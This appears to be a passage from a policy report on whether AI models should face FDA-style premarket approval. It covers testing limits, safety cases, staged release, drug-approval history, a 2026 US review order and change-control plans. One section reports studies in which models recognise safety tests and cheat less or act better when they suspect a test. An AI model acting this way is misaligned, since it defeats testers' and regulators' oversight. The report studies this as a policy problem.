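- **The model stays the same.** A new version, or the same version with a new tool, could have a different failure rate.
- **The model behaves as it would in real use.** It may not if it can tell that it is being tested.

The calculation also doesn't help with deliberate attackers, who don't pick their questions at random. If one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it once can keep using it or publish it. Testers have to search for such weaknesses as an attacker would, and they can report how hard they searched but can't rule out weaknesses they missed.

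### Models that suspect a test

Many current models recognize tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in 96% of cases. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found this ability in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, which scored 60% on the laboratory's measure. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

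A model can show signs of test awareness without behaving differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affected behavior by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimated whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

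A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

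*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, where an agent working on a long task ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect test awareness to make models look safer than they are. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and true and false explanations moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

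These findings may be consistent with each other. The line in peralice's experiment told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the testers wanted to see. A model may do well because it correctly identifies the purpose of a test, or badly because it responds as if the test had a different purpose. If so, a regulator can't correct the results by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

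More testing won't solve this. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real conversations but only once in 100,000 when it classifies a conversation as a likely test. It would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 such tests. The reviewer would then be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 3 in 10,000, when the true rate was 10 in 10,000.

Experts with good access to the models can disagree about what safety test results mean. AISI and Anthropic both found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the reason was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. A regulator deciding whether to approve one of those models would need to know which, because the improvement would carry over to real use only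 if it came from better training.

### Can a test score stand in for harm?

A clinical trial needs an *endpoint*, the measurement that decides whether the product has succeeded. Critics argue that choosing one for AI is a more basic problem than sample sizes or suspicious models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that a general-purpose model has no specific use to suggest an endpoint. It adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so evidence about a model may not stay useful for long.

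The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stricter regulation, agrees that there is no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI, but sees this as an opportunity for regulators. FDA staff and drug makers agree on endpoints for each disease. The institute argues that a regulator could set endpoints the same way for each use of AI, which would give companies a reason to develop better measurements. It accepts that this works less well for general-purpose models.

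The usual answer in medicine is a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. The two uplift studies show what surrogates might look like for biological weapons:

| What testers measure | What it stands in for | How well the two are linked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers to biology problems | The answers novices give with its help | Models alone often did better than the novices they helped, but on one problem set the novices beat the best model |
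| Novices' answers with a model's help | Novices' success in a laboratory | Large gains on the computer, but no clear gain in the laboratory |
| Novices' success in a laboratory | Their ability to make a weapon | Unknown, because nobody can ethically test it |

A surrogate test that exaggerates danger can still be useful. If a model did badly on the written problems, a regulator could probably approve it without an expensive laboratory trial, as long as the regulator left a margin for cases where a person and a model do better together. But this would clear few of the most capable models, because some already beat experts on such problems. For models that did well, the regulator would have to choose between running a slow trial and refusing a model that might be harmless.

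Researchers can check a drug's surrogate endpoint against later outcomes, as they could with imatinib's effect on blood counts and death rates. A regulator could check a surrogate for everyday harm from AI in the same way, for example by finding out whether a chatbot that scored well on test emergencies also sent real patients to hospital in time. It could not check a surrogate for biological attacks without waiting for attacks to happen. The critics are therefore right that nobody can validate an endpoint for the rarest and worst harms, but their claim is too strong for tutoring, medical advice and many other uses. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have already run randomized trials of AI in education, software development and political persuasion.

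### Safety arguments as evidence

If no single measurement is good enough, a developer can combine several in a structured safety argument, like the safety case Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023. The developer breaks a broad conclusion, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim.

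Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, deals with *misalignment*, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. It makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unknown misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely, and that the company's defences would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. The report then lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

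This approach suits AI better than a single trial because it can cover what the developer does with the model as well as what the model can do. For example, a mediocre test result might be acceptable if the model has no internet access and people check its work. The approach also forces the developer to state assumptions that a table of test scores would leave out.

One weakness is that the claims often depend on one another. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency and a 10% chance that the company's monitoring would miss it. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1%. But a model that can hide a tendency from testers may be good at hiding it from monitors too. If the chance of a miss for such a model is really 50%, the risk is 5%. Several claims may also rest on the same tests, so they could all be wrong if the model recognized those tests.

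A developer also chooses which claims to make and what evidence to offer. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that companies mostly define the measurements used in *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also objects that red-teaming looks for risks without showing that the product works. A safety argument written by the applicant has the same problem unless the regulator can demand evidence that the company didn't offer. Anthropic's report includes a review by its own model, Claude, so that review is not independent.

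An argument also has no obvious standard for passing. Two scientists can agree on whether an interval falls below a limit and still disagree about whether "somewhat likely" is good enough. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying some claims in advance, such as a limit on uplift, and letting the developer argue freely about the rest.

### Releasing a model in stages

The other reply to the critics is that some of the evidence can come from real use. Drug makers already have to pass a series of what the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) calls "approval gates". An AI developer could release a model to a small share of its users, monitor the results and ask for permission to continue.

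A limited release can produce evidence far faster than laboratory tests. If 1% of a billion daily queries went to the new model, it would handle 10 million on the first day. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which 10,000 tests without a failure couldn't rule out, it would fail about 3,000 times that day, and somebody would probably notice. If there were no failures, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 10 million. That limit is a thousand times lower than the one from the laboratory tests, though it would still allow about 300 failures a day after a full release.

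It would also let the regulator measure the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found between tests and real use. OpenAI has begun to track this gap, and an approval law could require every developer to do so. If a model behaved much better in tests than with its first million users, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the model's other test results.

However, the early users bear the risk, as volunteers do in a drug trial, and most of them won't know they are part of a test. The calculation again assumes that monitoring catches every failure. If it caught only one in ten, a first day with no detected failures would be compatible with 3,000 failures a day after full release instead of 300. If a chatbot tells a user to take the wrong dose, the conversation may show no sign of the mistake, because the user gets ill later and somewhere else.

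A staged release is least useful for the first harm discussed here, an attack planned with a model's help. The novices in the laboratory trial needed weeks to make progress, even with legal materials and a fully equipped laboratory, so an attacker would probably still be working when a short trial period ended. A careful attacker could also wait for the full release.

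## Running the review: delay and its cost

Every test in an approval process makes people who would benefit from a new model wait longer for it. The laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, and a regulator would then need time to study the results. Critics of premarket approval think this waiting does more harm than the tests prevent. They draw mainly on the history of drug approval, where economists have argued for more than fifty years about how much harm delay does.

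### What the 1962 law did to new drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman evaluated the 1962 law that made drug companies prove their products worked. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026), Peltzman found that the law had not measurably made drugs safer but had greatly slowed the arrival of new ones, leaving consumers worse off overall. A year later Wardell described a *drug lag*, in which a country's patients get new drugs later because approval there takes longer. Some drugs had been on sale in Britain and the rest of Europe for years before Americans could get them.

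Companies had been required since 1938 to show that their drugs were safe, so Peltzman's finding about safety is weaker evidence against the 1962 law than it seems. A fairer test of the law is whether patients took fewer ineffective drugs.

His finding about new drugs is harder to dismiss, but two things complicate it. First, any difference between the years before and after 1962 could partly reflect other changes. The thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing. Second, patients lose from a drug's absence only if it would have worked. When the FDA reviewed the products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it found that close to a third had no good evidence for any use. If the drugs that never arrived were similar, patients lost little from the absence of nearly a third of them, but many of the others might have helped.

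Wardell's comparison between countries avoids the first complication, since thalidomide frightened Europeans at least as much as Americans. But a lag between countries can have causes other than a slow regulator. Pearce cites a study of 242 rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. China had approved only 49.2% of them, with a median lag of 1,004 days. Some of that time may have passed before the companies applied in China. He also cites an estimate that Europeans lost more than 30,000 years of life through late access to two cancer drugs, but this figure includes delays by national health systems in agreeing to pay for them.

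Pearce goes well beyond this evidence when he claims that withholding good drugs from dying patients leads to thousands of deaths for each life saved by blocking bad drugs. He doesn't show how he arrived at that ratio. His narrower point, that the right amount of caution depends on the disease, is better. He cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer that weighed the harm of both kinds of error and put the best significance threshold for a trial between 23.9% and 27.8%, instead of the usual 2.5%, because patients with so little time lose more by missing a good drug than by trying a bad one.

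### How the FDA got faster

In 1987 the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to Zuabi and colleagues. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and within two years the median had fallen to 17 months. The application fee started at $100,000 and had reached about $2.4 million by 2016.

Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, collected the application and approval dates of all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after another law in 2012. Annual approvals almost doubled between those periods, from about 23 to 45.

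Along with the money, the FDA adopted time goals, which are now ten months for a standard review and six for a drug that promises a significant improvement. Important drugs had received priority before 1992, but without a time goal. Since 1997 the agency has also been able to start reading some applications before the company finishes them.

Part of the improvement came from more drugs using special designations or faster routes. About half of new drugs used at least one before 2012, and 74.4% did afterwards. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues point out that many of these routes don't require a drug to be better than existing treatments. The FDA had therefore opened its faster routes to drugs that patients needed less urgently.

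Even so, the drug lag that Wardell described had reversed. By 2016 the average FDA review was 40 days shorter than Japan's, 70 days shorter than Canada's and 174 days shorter than Europe's, according to Zuabi and colleagues. The FDA had already authorized 75% of the drugs that those places and Australia approved between 2004 and 2013. American companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so the old lag can't have been an unavoidable result of requiring approval. Much of it seems to have come from too few reviewers and a lack of deadlines.

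An AI regulator could charge fees too. A $2.4 million fee would be small compared with the roughly $100 million that Pistillo and Villalobos estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it would be a serious cost for a small firm adapting someone else's model.

Faster reviewing, however, doesn't shorten the laboratory work and trials that take up most of the 10 to 15 years a typical drug needs to get from discovery to approval. Covid vaccines arrived in about ten months because, as Pearce explains, the US government paid companies to overlap steps they normally do in sequence. For example, they expanded their factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. An AI developer could similarly start an uplift trial on an early version of a model while still training the final one, but the final version might turn out to be more capable than the one in the trial.

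### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Zuabi and colleagues believe that limited funding and pressure for speed have compromised drug safety. They note that the FDA eventually approved about 60% of the drugs it reviewed in the early 1990s and 80% by 2000. They also cite a Union of Concerned Scientists survey in which 18.4% of respondents said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or their conclusions in FDA documents.

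Neither figure shows that deadlines hurt patients. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but companies may also have stopped submitting weak applications once each carried a large fee. The survey is evidence of improper pressure, which could come from politicians or drug companies with or without a deadline.

A better test would compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved earlier, and count how many in each group the FDA later withdrew or gave serious new warnings. Even that comparison could mislead, because difficult cases take longest and would tend to cluster near the deadline anyway.

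The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when it passes. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA had not objected in time. Since 1962, it has had to wait for the agency's approval, however late. Legislators who set a fixed review period for AI models would have to choose between these rules. An understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through under the first rule and delay harmless ones under the second.

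### A voluntary 30-day review

In 2026, the United States tried a form of premarket review without the power to refuse a release. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking into computers. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*.

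The White House's draft order was much weaker. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked version from May. It would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if their developers agreed, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump still called off the signing at the last minute on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

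On June 2 Trump signed a version that cut the period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly wanted 14 days, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but the White House did not confirm this. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, expected some to object even to 30 days but called the voluntary approach a workable starting point.

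According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
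3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government. They can use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with a release to the partners. The order doesn't limit how long the public waits after that, so a company that followed every step could take well over a month to reach ordinary users.

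The process has no pass mark, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance. The NSA's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework in early August. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

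Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a highly secure environment and log everyone who used it. These precautions would partly address the danger of internal use, but only for the last month before release.

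The framework leaves out open models, which is a strange exception for a safety review. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model that turns out to be dangerous, so checking it before release matters more than checking a closed model, which the company can withdraw.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form, according to Axios. This makes the test results more reliable, since they apply to the product people will use. But it also means the review delays the release more, because the company has little work left to do while it waits.

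### What happened to the first models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic said the ban was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone (Londoño 2026, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*). Fable came back weeks later with new safeguards that send more requests to weaker models, so its users lost access for weeks and then got lower-quality service.

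OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners that day. Officials had cleared a wider launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than planned.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies no longer have a real choice after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the system as preapproval that is voluntary only on paper. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees. He opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the secret process may be worse, because a formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds and companies can predict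 roughly what it will ask for.

His comparison shows that the number of days is a poor measure of what a review costs. A company can use a 30-day wait to train support staff and sign up customers, but neither it nor the businesses that have built services on its product can plan for an order that takes the product away once people are using it.

The public also can't judge whether these reviews were worth the delay because, as Londoño points out, nobody outside the process knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. A 12-day delay was well worth it if the government found and fixed a serious weakness in GPT-5.6, but if it found nothing, the public gained only whatever reassurance it can take from a test whose details are not public.

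Some supporters of stronger rules still see the order as progress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order rejects an FDA for AI but creates a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It suggests adding independent assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It admits that this would take longer but calls the delay manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is plausible, but it would help to know whether the delay would be closer to three days or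 three weeks.

### Registration in China

China already has a compulsory system. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank critical of the White House's plans, Chinese officials designed their algorithm registry and safety reviews as a light requirement for products already in use. Over time, regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and in line with "core socialist values". This turned the registry into a licensing system that let the government veto any AI product Chinese citizens might use.

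The institute warns that Washington could soon end up in the same position, because a government that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. But China's censorship long predates its AI rules, so the registry may reflect the character of the Chinese government more than the effects of registration. Still, the example shows that an official who can delay a filing indefinitely doesn't need a legal power to refuse it. A time limit and a duty to give reasons would make it harder for registration to turn into an approval requirement in this way.

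China also complicates the argument that any review would lose America its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June that an FDA for AI could do that, and said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right about the gap, Chinese companies have stayed close behind even though their government can veto their products, though they might have been closer still without the veto.

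### The critics' case

Some opponents of approval would prefer that the government not intervene at all. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* names Adam Thierer as one of the libertarian writers who take this view. Others would accept voluntary tests but object to making release depend on them. Lyons's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) argues that compulsory vetting would do little for security while damaging innovation and competition.

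*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the argument from delay most fully. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that reached Americans in 1968, three years after it reached Europeans. The FDA took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The delays may not have caused all of those deaths, because doctors could prescribe propranolol off-label once it was on sale, though many are reluctant to do that without evidence.

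The essay then discusses how the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug would affect AI models, which often last only 10 to 15 months. This comparison is misleading because the FDA's own review takes less than a year of that time. Some of the rest is spent on trials that the law requires, but much of it is spent discovering the drug.

A fairer comparison is between each review and the commercial life of the product. Zuabi and colleagues estimate that a new drug has about ten years of patent protection left when the FDA approves it. A 9.9-month review equals about 8% of that. A 30-day review takes a similar share, 7–10%, of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. The 90 days in the May draft would have taken 20–30%. The critics are therefore right that a drug-style timetable is too slow for AI, but a month is no worse for an AI company than the current system is for a drug company.

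Their argument is weaker when they suggest that delaying a model could stop progress across the whole economy. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease may have no alternative, but someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one and misses only the improvements. Those improvements can matter a lot to a hospital defending itself against hackers, but they matter very little to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

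Stratfor, in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and Sacks worry more about competition with China. A 30-day delay equals 11–16% of the American lead as Sacks estimates it, and a 90-day delay equals a third to a half. "Every month counts," he said. But the delays don't add up from one model to the next. If every American model comes out 30 days late, users are still only 30 days behind where they would have been when the tenth one arrives. The developer can also keep working on the next model while the government tests the current one.

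The delay would build up only if developers had to release each model before they could make progress on the next, for example because sales pay for the computers or because they learn from users. Both reasons apply to some extent, and they matter more to a start-up with one product than to Google, which supports the critics' complaint that approval favours large companies.

Waiting for proof of harm is risky when a technology improves quickly. Winter and Bullock note that people tend to miss exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. The International Energy Agency, for example, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power grew about 25% a year for more than a decade. A government that expects AI to improve slowly may likewise introduce reviews only after dangerous models have arrived. This is a good reason to build testing capacity early,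 but it doesn't determine how long each test should take.

### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple formula can help with that question. A review pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *T* × *B*

where *p* is the probability that a model has a serious fault, *d* is the probability that the review finds it, *H* is the harm that finding it would avert, *T* is the number of days lost and *B* is the benefit people lose each day.

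Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and a review would find such a fault 30% of the time. The review then has a 0.3% chance of catching a fault. Suppose also that it takes 45 days, the period in Senator Mark Warner's bill, and that each day of delay costs the public $50 million, as it would if the new model were worth 50 cents a day more than the old one to each of 100 million people. The delay then costs $2.25 billion. For the review to be worth that, catching a fault must avert more than $750 billion in harm ($2.25 billion ÷ 0.003), which is equivalent to 75,000 deaths if a regulator values each life at $10 million.

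Few product faults could do that much damage. A chatbot that gave bad tax advice might cost its users $10 million a day, or about $300 million if it took a month for somebody to notice. A pandemic could easily cost more than $750 billion. With these inputs, a 45-day review makes sense only for catastrophic dangers, and a regulator would do better to look for ordinary faults after release.

The inputs are invented, though, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

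| What changes from the first example | Harm the review must avert |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $750 billion |
| The delay is 12 days, as with GPT-5.6 | $200 billion |
| The delay is 90 days, as in the May draft | $1.5 trillion |
| The review finds 90% of serious faults | $250 billion |
| 10% of models have a serious fault | $75 billion |
| The delay costs $5 million a day | $75 billion |
| 10% have a fault, the review finds 90% of them, and a 14-day delay costs $5 million a day | About $780 million |
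| 0.1% have a fault, the review finds 10% of them, and a 90-day delay costs $500 million a day | $450 trillion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 500,000. A supporter and a critic of approval could accept the formula and still disagree completely, because they imagine different models and tests. Their disagreement about *p* is the hardest to settle, since there is no long record of catastrophic AI faults to estimate it from.

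The formula also shows that a longer review can be easier to justify than a shorter one if it finds enough additional faults. Suppose 15 more days of testing would raise the chance of finding a fault from 30% to 50%. The cost of the delay would rise to $3 billion, but the harm needed to justify it would fall from $750 billion to $600 billion.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits false alarms, which weaken the case for approval. If the review wrongly held back 5% of harmless models for another 90 days, the expected cost would rise by about $220 million, and the harm needed to justify the review would be about $820 billion. This is a modest change, but a regulator that feared blame for a disaster might hold back far more than 5% of harmless models.

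Deterrence, by contrast, makes the review easier to justify, because developers may take more care if they know that someone will check their work. Suppose 2% of models would have a serious fault without a review, the prospect of a review cuts this to 1%, and the review catches 30% of those. The share of models released with a fault falls from 2% to 0.7%, so the harm needed to justify the review is $2.25 billion ÷ 0.013, or about $173 billion. That is less than a quarter of the original figure, and most of the gain comes from faults that developers prevent before the review.

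A review may also delay release by less than its full length. If a company would have spent 30 of the 45 days on its own tests anyway, the review adds only 15, and the harm needed to justify the delay falls to $250 billion. According to Görgen, the Commerce Department's testing centre had nominally carried out 40 pre-deployment evaluations of models by May 2026, without any general waiting period. Joint testing of this kind could save a lot of time, provided the government's testers were free to look for problems the company had not considered.

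*H* is easy to overstate. It should count only the harm that would have happened without the review, which might be less if somebody would have noticed the fault soon after release and withdrawn the model. If a foreign company is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping the American one may only postpone the harm. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use the time well. Under the June order, trusted partners can use a new model to repair weaknesses in power grids and hospitals before attackers get it, so a delay can prevent harm even if the model has no fault for a reviewer to find.

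Using a single number for *d* can overstate how well a review catches the most dangerous failures. A review might find 90% of ordinary mistakes but miss most cases in which a model behaves well because it detects the test. If those are the cases that could lead to a catastrophe, an average of 30% is far too high for them. With *d* at 3%, the harm needed to justify the 45-day delay would be $7.5 trillion.

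Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Most people who wait for a model lose only a little, and most would have chosen to use it. The victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic may never have used the model. A government might reasonably accept a large total loss from delay to protect people who had no say in the risk. But some people who wait could lose a great deal, such as a patient whose doctor could have used the model to identify a rare disease.

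## Handling updates and withdrawals after approval

An AI product can change the day after a regulator approves it, whereas every pill in a pharmacy should contain the same compound as the pills in the trials. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA's August 2026 paper on generative devices lists parts that may change, including the underlying model, its standing instructions, how it looks up information, the guardrails that block some answers and the user interface.

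Changing the system around a model can matter as much as retraining it. For example, ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls can make OpenAI's models far less likely to break into computer systems, and removing them could undo that improvement.

A company other than the seller may change the product. If a medical app runs on another firm's model, that firm can update the model on its own initiative, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

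If a regulator required a new application for every change, a company that updated its model monthly and waited 30 days for each review would have an update under review nearly all year.

### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device generally needs new permission for any change that affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, the FDA offers an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*, a list of future changes that the agency clears along with the device. The agency raised the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

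The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will reach every device or only some hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will deliver each update and tell users about it.
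- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks.

A maker can update the device without a new application as long as it follows its plan. If it departs from the plan, it would generally be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can have seized.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. One hypothetical example in the guidance is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original. After one round of retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to add this ability to the label, because the plan included no way to test it.

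Another hypothetical device helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its plan allows it to run on new smartphones with good enough cameras, but using a thermal camera or releasing a version for patients would require a new application. Even a planned change can require one. The maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised to use, so it must apply again.

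The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses of accuracy don't add up unnoticed over several updates. For a similar reason, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that preceded the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version through a new application.

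Fibresolve is a program for diagnosing a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its maker updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original version. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets, and the maker checked that it did not do worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

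Most makers have not used this option. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, only 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Some makers may not intend to change their devices much, and others may not know early enough what they will want to change.

### Could a plan cover a chat model?

The chat model with the draft label for coding, tutoring and health questions shows how far this method could stretch. The answers below apply the FDA's approach for devices to it:

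| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer code, while still fixing at least 60% of reported faults | Yes, if the plan sets the test in advance |
| Recognizing emergencies that users describe in Spanish | Perhaps, if the plan names the language and includes a test in it |
| Letting the model book medical appointments | Probably not, because the model would start to act as well as inform |
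| Offering the tutor to eight-year-olds | No, because the users would be different |
| Retraining for better coding that also makes the model much better at virology | No, because nobody planned or tested the new ability |

The last row describes the hardest problem. Developers of general-purpose models retrain them partly to gain new abilities, and they often can't predict which ones will appear. The monitor's ability to predict instability does little harm if the maker leaves that ability off the label and the device never shows a prediction. But a model that has become good at virology can help users with it regardless of what its label says.

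A plan for such a model would therefore need to limit what the model can do as well as list the permitted changes. The developer could update the model freely while it scored below set thresholds on tests for dangerous abilities, but would have to apply again once it crossed them. This would allow routine improvements quickly, but it would depend on the tests to detect dangerous ones, and some models can recognize when they are being tested.

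A plan also doesn't help when performance changes without an update. For example, a health chatbot may get worse because people start asking about a drug that came out after its training. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality rules a change in design triggers new checks, so this kind of decline could fail to trigger them. The FDA has suggested repeating the original tests at intervals, having doctors review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. According to Covington, it has also asked how an app's maker could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to updates to another firm's model.

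These are still only questions for public comment. The FDA took more than five years to turn its 2019 proposal on change control plans into final guidance, and Covington warns that guidance on generative AI could also be years away.

### What happened to AI devices after clearance

The FDA's list of authorized AI devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). These devices are the largest group of AI products to go through government review, and researchers have studied how often makers had to recall them. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, because the maker can sometimes correct it where it is.

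*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA authorized up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically 458 days after authorization.

| Clinical study of performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

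Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to face a recall as those with one. Hardware is another explanation for these recalls, so better testing might not have prevented most of them. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

Once Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the gap shrank. For a typical device with hardware, they estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the ranges around these estimates were wide and overlapped. They treated a link as evidence if there was at least an 80% probability that its direction was the one they found, which is a lenient standard.

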